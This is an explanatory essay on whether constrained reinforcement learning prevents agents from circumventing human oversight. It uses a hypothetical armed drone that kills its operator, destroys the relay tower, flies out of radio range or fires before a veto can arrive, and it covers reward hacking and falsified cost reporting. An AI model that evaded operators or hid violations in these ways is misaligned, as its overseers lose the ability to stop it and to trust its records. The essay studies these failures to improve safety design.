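# Whether constraint-based reinforcement learning prevents agents from circumventing oversight channels

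## What is the worry, and what is constrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains software by reward. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits. The designer names events that should be rare or absent, counts them separately from the score, and looks for the best-scoring behaviour that keeps the count within bounds. Typical uses are robots that should not hit people and cars that should not collide. The method is also relevant to human oversight. People who supervise an agent sometimes stop it from doing what earns reward, so the agent can earn more reward by preventing them from intervening.

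A story that went viral in 2023 illustrates the hazard, though the simulation it describes never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then chief of AI test and operations at the US Air Force, told it that May at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. In the Society's summary, which The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* reproduced, an AI-controlled drone was trained to find surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them. A human operator gave the final go or no-go, and every no-go kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it attacked the communication tower the operator used to send orders.

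On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said that no such testing had taken place, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and that the "simulation" was a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident occurred as he first described it, and no trace of who had devised the thought experiment. The story therefore illustrates the worry but is not evidence about what trained systems do.

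The story is also a little shaky as engineering. According to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, a human still had to approve each strike. If so, the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator, because no approval could arrive afterwards. The story works only if the drone may fire unless somebody tells it not to. The War Zone also asked why the designers would make the drone lose points for attacking its own side when they could have blocked the option outright, for instance by geofencing (a software boundary that the aircraft cannot cross).

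Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the drone experiment, but he still maintained that it would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. That claim is about incentives, and its truth does not depend on whether the experiment took place.

### Reward, policy and return

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it with five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

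A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For the drone, it would include where the aircraft, the missile sites, the tower and the operator are, which of them are still intact, and the last order received. An action is something the agent can do next, such as turn, fire or wait. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after the agent acts. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward is the number the agent receives at each step, and the discount factor makes later rewards count for less than early ones.

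A policy, for which the usual symbol is $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses: for each state it gives a probability to each action. The return is the total reward, possibly discounted, that the agent collects in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Since both the world and the policy can involve chance, training aims at the highest return on average:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

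This formula has no term for obedience. The operator appears in it only as part of the state, like wind or terrain, and an order to hold fire matters only if it affects how many points the drone can still score.

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, with no discounting, and the operator vetoes three of the strikes. A policy that obeys every veto returns 7, while one that kills the operator first and then destroys all ten sites returns 10. A training algorithm that searches well will settle on the second policy, provided that the simulator makes the attack possible and the agent comes across it, by accident or by planning. The three extra points are enough to produce this result, without any malice or wish to be free of supervision.

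### From a penalty to a budget

Hamilton's trainers responded to the attack by adding a penalty, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward when a forbidden event occurs. With the numbers above, a penalty of 2 leaves the attack worth 8, which is still more than 7, while a penalty of 4 reduces it to 6. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated test environments, explains the difference between a penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

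The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts this into mathematics. It adds to the MDP a cost function $c(s,a)$, which counts forbidden events, and a budget $d$, which is the amount of cost that the designer allows. Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy, summed over the episode in the same way as the reward. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

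The goal in constrained reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the budget. A designer may use several cost functions, each with its own budget, and the policy must then stay within all of them.

The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose applications are quite different from armed drones. The publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high, and one chapter covers a single-server queue. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the framework as the main way to state safety requirements for learning agents. They objected to fixed penalties because a designer cannot work out before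 training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety, and because a penalty that yields a safe policy at the end of training may not keep the agent safe while it is still learning.

Kushwaha and colleagues report from Altman's book that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that looks only at the current state, and that this policy may have to be random. For example, suppose for now that the drone can only obey every veto or kill the operator, with a cost of 1 for killing and 0 for obeying. With a budget of 0, the best permitted policy always obeys and returns 7. With a budget of 0.1, which no sensible designer would set, the best permitted policy obeys with probability 0.9 in each episode and kills the operator with probability 0.1. Its expected return is 7.3, and it satisfies the constraint exactly.

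That result also shows that a constraint is more than a penalty of the right size. Always attacking scores best if the penalty is below 3 points, and never attacking scores best if it is above 3. At exactly 3, the two options and every mixture of them score the same, so the penalised reward does not favour the one-in-ten mixture over killing the operator every time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a technical blog post, makes the general point that fixing the penalty in advance, even at its ideal value, does not guarantee the solution of the constrained problem. Many algorithms therefore keep adjusting the penalty during training, where it is called a Lagrange multiplier.

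A budget also has a practical advantage. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, point out that a constraint sets an explicit level. People can check whether a trained model meets it, and anyone who loosens it must do so openly. Lowering a penalty also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. For a rule as serious as "do not attack the operator", this counts in favour of constraints, whatever their other limits.

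### Oversight channels and circumvention

The tower in Hamilton's story matters because orders pass through it. An oversight channel is any path by which people observe, correct or stop an agent. The drone would have several:

- the operator, who judges each target and can refuse a strike;
- the communication link, which includes the tower, the radio on the aircraft and the airwaves between them;
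- the off switch, whether that is a remote kill switch or a device that cuts only the weapons or the engine;
- the cameras, instruments and logs from which people learn what the drone has done;
- the reporting of rewards and costs, by which the training process learns what to encourage and what to limit.

An agent could affect every one of these, often in more than one way. It could destroy the tower, jam the radio, fly behind a hill that blocks the signal, or fire before the operator has time to answer. It could also leave the equipment alone and keep the operator from objecting by sending a picture in which the forbidden target looks like a permitted one.

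Circumvention is behaviour that gains reward by making an oversight channel ineffective, whatever the means. A drone that crashes into the tower in bad weather damages a channel but does not circumvent it, because the crash earns no reward. The case is harder if the drone flies behind the hill and loses its radio signal. If it went that way because the route is shorter, and would have scored just as well with the radio working, the lost signal is a side effect. If the extra reward comes from strikes that the operator would have vetoed, the flight is circumvention, even though no line of code refers to the radio and the agent has no representation of "escaping control". The definition leaves out the agent's intentions because they are hard to establish in a trained network and the operator loses control either way.

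The opposite is a compliant policy, which leaves every oversight channel working and obeys the commands sent through it. In the example with ten sites, this is the policy that returns 7. Constraints would have to make this policy, or another that defers to the operator as much, the best one available.

### Three ways the question can come out

The CMDP formula limits average cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still sometimes commit the act it names. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 25 per episode, which a policy can meet even if one episode in ten costs four times as much. (The bad episode contributes 10 to the average, so the other nine may cost up to about 16 each.) This may be tolerable when the cost counts moments above a speed limit, as in one of the paper's two groups of tasks, but it is plainly the wrong kind of guarantee when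 an operator's life is at stake.

Researchers have proposed stricter constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common formulations, ranging from a limit on the expected total cost to a hard constraint that must hold with certainty at every step. Setting the budget to zero also rules out violations in theory, because if costs are never negative and their average is zero, the forbidden event has probability zero. But this is guaranteed only for the exact solution. Training finds an approximate one, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, notes that approximation or sampling errors can push even the expected cost over its limit.

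Even a perfect solution, in which the drone never harms the operator, can leave other acts that serve the same end unconstrained. In the example, a drone that destroys the tower collects all ten points at a cost of zero, because the cost function counts only attacks on the operator. Ray and colleagues responded to a similar objection in 2019. Critics had said that somebody still has to write the cost function and may leave out a dangerous behaviour, so constraints merely move the difficulty of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues replied that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions, and that keeping the "don'ts" apart from the "dos" should make both easier to learn.

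They also expected prohibitions to carry over from task to task. Their example is a rule against physically striking a human, which applies whatever the robot is building. That rule would protect Hamilton's operator on any mission, but a drone could destroy the tower without breaking the rule, because the tower is not a human. A cost function can count almost anything a designer can describe, but the prohibition works only if the description covers every route to the same result, including routes nobody has thought of. An agent's move to a route the description misses is usually called the nearest unblocked strategy.

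Another question is whether the agent can affect the cost signal itself. A CMDP by definition assigns a correct cost $c(s,a)$ to each state and action, and the learning algorithm receives that number. A simulator can come close to this. In OpenAI's environments, the program that moves the simulated robot also detects when the robot has run into something and adds the cost. Outside a simulator, the number has to come from a source such as a sensor, a log file or a person who files a report, and it has to reach the place where training happens. If the operator is the one who reports violations, a drone that kills the operator may register a cost of zero, and the records would then show that the drone satisfied a constraint meant to forbid that killing.

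## If one way of silencing the operator is forbidden, does the agent take another?

Suppose the cost signal is accurate and training finds the best policy the constraint allows. The drone's behavior then depends on which acts the designer has listed as forbidden. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the drone has four ways to circumvent the operator, and the designer forbids them one at a time.

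### Closing the routes one at a time

As before, the drone can strike ten targets worth 1 point each, and it may fire unless the operator objects. The operator now vetoes four of the strikes, so a drone that obeys scores 6. If the drone attacks the operator first, it uses some time and ammunition but can then strike all ten targets, and it scores 9.5 on average. If it destroys the communication tower instead, it uses more of both and scores 9. If it flies out of radio range, it uses fuel and scores 8.5. It can also strike each target before a veto can arrive, but its hurried shots miss more often, so it scores 8.

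A designer who forbids whatever the drone did last, with a budget of zero each time, gets this sequence:

| Forbidden so far | Best remaining policy | Return | Can the operator stop a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attack the operator | 9.5 | No |
| Attacking the operator | Destroy the tower | 9 | No |
| The above and destroying the tower | Fly out of radio range | 8.5 | No |
| The above and flying out of range | Strike before a veto can arrive | 8 | No |
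| All four routes | Obey | 6 | Yes |

The first ban is worthwhile because it keeps the operator alive. But each of the first three bans lowers the drone's return by only half a point, and none of them lets the operator stop a strike. Obedience becomes the best policy only when the designer bans the last way of silencing the operator. The order of the bans doesn't matter, because any three leave one available that returns at least 8 points.

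The records would look encouraging long before then. After the first ban, the logs contain no attacks on the operator and a return of 9 instead of 9.5. They would look much the same if the constraint had solved the problem with little loss of return.

A small penalty can cause the same switch. If the designer subtracts 0.6 for attacking the operator, the attack is worth 8.9 and the drone turns to the tower, which is worth 9. A designer who raises the penalty gradually will see attacks on the operator stop just above 0.5 and may well leave it there. Raising it past 3.5 would make obedience worth more than the attack, but the drone would still choose the tower.

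### What the constraint has to exclude

In the notation of *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of policies that keep every listed cost within its budget. Write $J^{\circ}$ for the highest return that a compliant policy can reach, which is 6 in the example. Assume that the constraint permits a policy that reaches it, and leave aside policies that damage an oversight channel by accident. Then a compliant policy is optimal exactly when

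$$\text{no circumventing policy in } \Pi_{\text{safe}} \text{ has a return above } J^{\circ}.$$

The proof has two cases. If the constraint permits a policy that beats every compliant one, no compliant policy is optimal. If it permits no such policy, the best compliant policy is optimal because no permitted policy beats it.

If a circumventing policy ties exactly with the best compliant one, training may end with either, so a careful designer would also ban routes that tie. The designer can ignore routes that score lower. If the drone could also shoot down a relay satellite, but doing so left it with only 5 points, no ban would be necessary. The condition is demanding because a single omission breaks it. If the designer bans 99 of the 100 routes that score higher than the best compliant policy, the optimal policy still circumvents oversight through the remaining one.

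Better optimisation cannot make up for the omission. Many constrained algorithms look for a policy that maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable price on cost. Suppose the cost function counts only attacks on the operator. Destroying the tower and obeying then both have a cost of zero, and the tower leads by 9 − 6 = 3 points whatever the value of $\lambda$. Raising the price a thousandfold changes nothing, because neither policy pays it.

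*CSPO* addresses a different problem. Ordinary Lagrangian updates can overshoot the constraint boundary and oscillate, so the method stabilizes them by scaling each correction to how sharply the cost responds. This helps if the costs are right, but if the drone has no cost for destroying the tower, it would more reliably learn to destroy it. A worse algorithm might have settled on obedience by luck. Replacing the average budget with a hard constraint would not help either, because it would enforce the same incomplete list of costs more strictly.

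Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes a similar point about Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm. It assumes that the constraints are correctly specified, and an agent can satisfy all of them while exploiting faults in the reward. Singha proposes discounting the reward wherever several value estimates disagree, or wherever human annotators do. This might restrain a drone that has little experience of operating without a tower, but the value estimates would disagree less as the drone gained that experience.

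### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, described the general problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital. In his example, programmers build an AI to increase human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, which the programmers then penalise. The AI moves on to cocaine, and later to research on a drug that is not on their list. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then considers paying humans to do it, then an advertising campaign to make people take heroin voluntarily. Each patch appears to work until the AI can conceive of another option. Eventually the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will, and it finds that it can alter human brains to produce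 their own opiates.

The argument has three premises:

1. The system chooses acts for their consequences, or runs some other search with the same effect. If it picked an act because the act leads to a goal, a similar act will often lead there too.
2. The domain is rich, so that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar acts. Tic-tac-toe is not rich in this sense: a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is a strategic equivalent.
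3. The designers cannot define exactly what they value. Chess is complicated, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to patch a chess program each time it finds a new way to reach a bad position.

Yudkowsky concluded that advanced systems should work within a set of strategies that people have actively approved, instead of everything conceivable minus a blacklist. (A rule that the drone may fire only after the operator approves would be a modest step in that direction.)

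Reinforcement learning meets the first premise to the extent that training searches well. The second is true of a drone among real hills, radios and people, but not of a small simulator in which the designer programmed every possible action. The third is more doubtful here than in Yudkowsky's example, because whether an order reached the drone and whether the drone obeyed it are far narrower questions than what makes people happy. If a designer could define the operator's control as exactly as the rules of chess define checkmate, one constraint might cover all four routes. Writing that definition is not trivial, because in the early strike no order exists when the drone fires, so the definition would have to include the operator's chance to give one.

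"Nearest" is also a little misleading, because the solution to a CMDP is the best permitted policy, however little it resembles the forbidden one. Flying behind a hill, for example, has little in common with killing the operator. Similarity still matters because acts that resemble a successful act are likely to succeed too, and because training usually starts from the existing policy and so tends to reach similar alternatives first.

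Yudkowsky's evidence is that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest legal one. A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example involving a program. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to hold some tonnage back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that fresh ships could replace damaged ones at the front. The organisers made the exchange slower. By Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, and one of the new designs was a ship that sank itself when damaged to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

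Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's entry that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties. He took the problem as a reason to avoid agents with explicit, directly defined goals. Yudkowsky replied that he expected advanced agents of other designs to also end up searching a rich space for a maximum. Whichever of them is right about future designs, the problem still applies to constrained reinforcement learning, because the designer states a reward to maximise and lists the exceptions.

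### Could the agent learn what the patches have in common?

In his post, Armstrong starts from the same problem and asks whether the agent could do the generalising. A cleaning robot hurries and breaks a white vase. The designers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one. They could instead have the robot treat these bans as examples and learn from them that it should not break vases. Armstrong pointed out that some learning of this kind is unavoidable, since even the rule about white vases has to hold in every room and every light. He hoped an AI might generalise much further, and work out that it should not imprison small children from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people.

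This would help in the drone case. After bans on attacking the operator and destroying the tower, a learner might infer the rule "do not prevent orders from arriving", which also excludes flying out of range. But the same two bans fit the rule "do not attack your own side", which permits both flying out of range and the early strike. More examples would narrow the choice only if they included cases where the two rules give different results, and the designer can't supply such cases without already having some idea of which routes the bans miss.

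Readers of the post disagreed about which rule a neural network would learn. One suggested that networks favour the simplest rule that fits, and that "vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only if the simple rule is the one people want. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest account of the reward may be that it comes from the button. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post. He continued to work on the underlying problem and co-wrote *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which argues that alignment requires an AI to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to more general ones.

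Experiments partly support this hope. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies cheating by models that write code, applied a flat penalty whenever it detected a cheat during training. With larger penalties, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated less on programming tests outside its training task. Its cheating rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. So penalizing one cheat can teach a model more than to avoid that cheat in that task. But the new problems were also programming problems, so they were much closer to the training task than children are to vases.

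*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tried to learn the constraint. A neural network inferred what was forbidden from recordings of expert and less skilled behaviour, and the true constraint was kept hidden for testing. On five simulated control tasks, the agents broke the true constraint 34.6 to 96.8 per cent less often than agents trained with an earlier method, but they still broke it on every task. Under the coverage condition, the average reduction matters less than whether errors in the learned constraint leave a rewarding route open, because an agent that optimises against a learned cost function is rewarded for finding those errors.

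Learned restraint and a built-in ban also fail in different ways. In the mathematical model of *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), an agent learns from human reactions that a certain task is unwelcome in a certain situation. After $n$ experiences of a situation in which people never reward the task, the probability that the agent does it anyway is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe its initial leaning. With both equal to 1, the probability is 1 per cent after 98 experiences, and it never reaches zero. A prohibition that removes the action gives zero immediately, but the agent can then never learn that the prohibition was a mistake. For the drone it would be reasonable to use both, with outright bans on the routes the designer can name and learned restraint for whatever those bans miss. The combination is still weaker than a guarantee on the routes nobody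 named.

Showing an agent the earlier patches is not enough to make it respect their purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write high-scoring strategies in 72 simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they wrote a patch against it, added the patch to the model's instructions and gave zero reward to any later strategy that violated the patch. The model could see every earlier patch, which is the information Armstrong wanted a learner to generalise from. In longer runs, it often kept the same exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patches. The reward scheme encouraged this, since a strategy that followed the wording of every patch could still earn reward. For Armstrong's proposal to work, the inferred purpose must count in the objective,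 or at least shape the policy more strongly than the reward for getting around it.

### When no substitute appears

Banning one way of silencing the operator sometimes does keep the agent from taking another, because the coverage condition describes the best permitted policy, which training may never find. Suppose the tower falls only after three hits. The first two use ammunition and gain nothing, so a drone that learns by trial and error may stop attacking the tower before it discovers that a third hit would help. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, found something similar in a mathematical model of penalties on cheating, where an alternative that earned more reward but was very rare at first did not always spread within a training run.

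This protection lasts only as long as the search stays weak. Liu and colleagues tried to weaken the search in three of their environments. Without a defence, the model rediscovered on average 70 per cent of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed. The most effective defence, making the model's outputs less varied, lowered this only to 57 per cent, and it worked by narrowing the exploration that the model needs to improve at anything. Making the scoring rules' penalties up to twenty times heavier delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total found.

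Substitution can also stop because the agent has no other routes left. In environments where Liu and colleagues had planted specific loopholes, the model soon found them and discovery levelled off. In their versions of real regulations, it was still finding new loopholes after 100 rounds of training and patching. A constraint may therefore perform much better in a small simulator, where the only routes are those somebody programmed, than it would outside.

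The remaining possibility is that the other routes return much less than the first. If attacking the operator returned 9.5 and every other circumvention returned less than 6, banning the attack would be enough. Designers can sometimes lower the other returns by physical means. Protecting a tower well makes it harder to destroy, and adding a backup transmitter makes destroying it less useful. They would have to do this for every remaining route that would otherwise be worth taking.

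The number of bans needed also depends on how often the operator vetoes the drone's choices. With one veto instead of four, obedience scores 9 points and only attacking the operator scores more, so a single ban removes all gain from circumvention. With six vetoes, obedience scores 4, and the satellite route, which scores 5 and was previously safe to leave unbanned, becomes the better option. This qualifies the hope of Ray and colleagues that prohibitions will carry over from task to task. Even if each prohibition carries over, a list that was long enough for one mission can be too short for another, most likely when the operator has the most to object to.

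Liu and colleagues saw diminishing returns in their longer runs. The best scores came early, and many of the later loopholes scored low. However, their training method ranked strategies against others from the same round, so a slight advantage could receive as much reward as a large one. Their results therefore cannot show whether shrinking gains would eventually have ended the search under an ordinary reward.

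### Neglect of what nobody measures

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model to argue that incomplete measurement always distorts what an agent does. In the original model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. This helps explain why firms may pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

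Wang and Huang start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions, $N$ of them.
- The evaluation covers only $K$ dimensions, with $K$ smaller than $N$.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort, or computation, to divide among the dimensions.
- Tools interact, so that an agent with more tools has more dimensions of quality to get right, including some that concern pairs of tools.

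They then add an assumption about how the agent weighs each dimension. Let $w_i$ be the importance of dimension $i$ to the designer and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation. The agent behaves as though the weight were

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if the evaluation covers } i, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)w_i \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the aims it has absorbed from its designer. It is not a Lagrange multiplier. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

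The main proposition is that, under the first four axioms, the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than would be best for the designer. The agent puts in strictly less when both amounts are above zero, and the designer ends up worse off. The proof compares the agent's weights with the designer's. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. Since total effort is fixed, effort moves towards the measured dimensions.

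For example, if an agent splits 10 units of effort between two equally important dimensions, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the designer would like 5 units on each. If the evaluation covers only one dimension, with $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, and it spends 8 units on the measured dimension and 2 on the other. Total quality falls from about 4.47 to 4.24. The loss is modest because the agent still gives the unmeasured dimension some weight, and it would grow as $\lambda$ approached 1.

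The fifth axiom extends the argument to agents with many tools. With $T$ tools there are at least

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 40 tools give at least 820. An evaluation team that could cover five dimensions per tool would reach 50 of the 55 in the first case but only 200 of the 820 in the second. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share tends to zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and they think it generally will, since adding a tool is much cheaper than testing it against all the others. At practical sizes the figures depend heavily on $\alpha$. If one pair in ten interacts, 40 tools give a lower bound of 118, and the same team could cover all of those. Nor does a falling share by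 itself show how much harm follows, since the uncovered dimensions may be trivial.

A single overall score could replace all these separate checks if it responded correctly to each dimension they cover. Wang and Huang also reject a single score, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But if the score equalled the designer's own objective, maximising it would give the designer exactly the right division of effort, however many dimensions lay behind it. For the drone, a single cost that reliably counted every strike the operator would have vetoed would deal with all four routes, without separate counts of towers, hills and hurried shots.

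Neglect of unmeasured quality also differs from sabotage of oversight. In Wang and Huang's model, effort cannot be negative, so an agent that gets no credit for maintaining the radio link will spend too little effort on maintenance but won't work to break the link. The drone destroys the tower because doing so makes four vetoed targets available, and a lack of credit for towers would not be enough to explain this. A ground crew can maintain a link that the drone neglects, but a drone that gains from silencing the operator has reason to undo the crew's work.

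*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that comes closer to describing sabotage. In it, an agent maximises a proxy that omits some of the attributes people care about, and all attributes compete within limits on what is feasible. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If a radio link were omitted, the agent would eliminate it entirely. But the result applies only if degrading the link lets the agent obtain more of something in the proxy, which is true of the drone but need not be true of an agent whose operator seldom objects.

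Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, further honest work brings so little extra reward that an agent does better by making its outputs harder to assess. Their argument for such a threshold is partial and leaves a necessary step unproved. They also describe an agent that confuses its evaluator, which is less extreme than attacking the person who can say no.

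## How firmly does a constraint hold for the act it names?

Suppose that attacking the operator is the drone's only way to avoid a veto, and that the cost signal records every attack correctly. One constraint is then enough, provided that it holds. With four vetoes, the drone scores 6 if it obeys and 9.5 if it attacks, and an attack has a cost of 1. If it attacks in a share $p$ of episodes, then

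$$J_R = 6 + 3.5\,p, \qquad J_C = p.$$

A fixed penalty above 3.5 deters the attack, and a budget of 0 rules it out. With a budget of 0.1 attacks per episode, the agent's optimal policy is to attack in a tenth of episodes, which raises its expected return from 6 to 6.35.

### The Lagrangian method

Most constrained algorithms use the combined objective given earlier, $L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda$ is the price on cost. They alternate between two steps, which *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, sets out in their standard form. The first step changes the policy a little in the direction that raises $L$ at the current price. The second changes the price:

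$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast.

For the drone, the combined objective is $6 + \lambda d + (3.5-\lambda)\,p$, so its best policy is to attack in every episode if $\lambda$ is below 3.5 and never if it is above. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.4 and, for simplicity, the drone finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ in every round of training. $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the drone attacks in every episode and $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 per round. After ten rounds $\lambda$ reaches 3.6 and the drone stops attacking. The attack rate is now 0.1 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.04 per round, to 3.56, 3.52 and then 3.48. Because 3.48 is below 3.5, the drone attacks throughout the next round,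 which raises $\lambda$ to 3.84. It then takes nine rounds without attacks for $\lambda$ to fall back to 3.48.

From then on the drone attacks in exactly one round out of ten, so its average cost is on budget. But it switches between always attacking and never attacking, and never learns the policy that attacks in a tenth of episodes. If training stops in a round when it attacks, the designer is left with a drone that attacks every operator it meets.

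A budget of zero removes the cycle because the cost cannot go below zero, so the penalty weight never falls. Once the weight passes 3.5, it stays above that level and the drone obeys from then on.

*MC-CPO* (2026) reports a trained system that behaved in much this way. In a simulated tutoring environment, one action, labelled a hack, earned more engagement than safe teaching. Without a constraint, the agent learned to choose the hack almost every time, with a return of 0.999. With a constraint and an adjustable multiplier, the probability of the hack fell towards zero after some early violations, and the return settled at 0.600, the value theory predicts for the safe policy. A constraint can therefore hold for a named act even when avoiding that act lowers the agent's return by two fifths.

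### Problems that no fixed price can solve

When the penalty weight is exactly 3.5 and the budget is 0.1, the combined objective equals 6.35, the best return the constraint allows, for every value of $p$. The designer can therefore use the right weight to find the best permitted policy's return, but not to identify the policy.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same thing happens in ordinary tasks. In its example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle area between them. From the middle, it has to move to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the middle. The best policy chooses between the two available options with equal probability, so the robot spends a third of its time in each place.

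No fixed weighting of the rewards makes that policy the only optimal one. If time in each region is worth less than time in the middle, the robot does best by returning to the middle at every chance, and it spends half its time there. If one region is worth more than both the middle and the other region, the robot does best by staying in that region forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy scores equally.

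Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solved the problem by continuing to update the multipliers after training, while the robot works. The policy receives the current multipliers as part of its state, and these track how far the robot has fallen behind in each region. The researchers proved that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. It does so by switching between policies, none of which meets the requirements alone.

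This works well for a patrol, but a drone with a budget of 0.1 would use the same memory to obey until its average was low enough to allow an attack. The long-run average also assumes that another operator will be there for the next episode. And the proof assumes that some policy satisfies each requirement by some margin, which is impossible with a budget of zero because no policy can have fewer than zero attacks. A designer would want a budget of zero, and the drone example works with one, but the theorem does not cover it.

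### Why violations occur during training

Some violations happen because the multiplier starts low. In the example, the drone attacks for ten rounds before the multiplier is high enough to stop it. The designer could start with a high multiplier instead. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, with an initial multiplier of 1,000. It kept the simplest of their simulated robots within the limit, but could reduce the return substantially.

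They also argued that a high initial multiplier is not a lasting solution, because the multiplier falls while the agent behaves well and the agent may later learn something that requires a higher one. One of their tasks rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower zone. Under ordinary Lagrangian training, the robot roughly satisfied the constraint until it learned to run at about iteration 350, and then its constraint violations spiked. A drone that has not yet learned to aim at the operator would look equally compliant, and its multiplier would be low when it did learn.

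Further violations occur because, in practice, training changes the policy gradually, so the policy lags behind changes in the multipliers. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary Lagrangian method on the patrol task, one multiplier crossed the critical value at about run 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about run 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, so it overshot the critical value.

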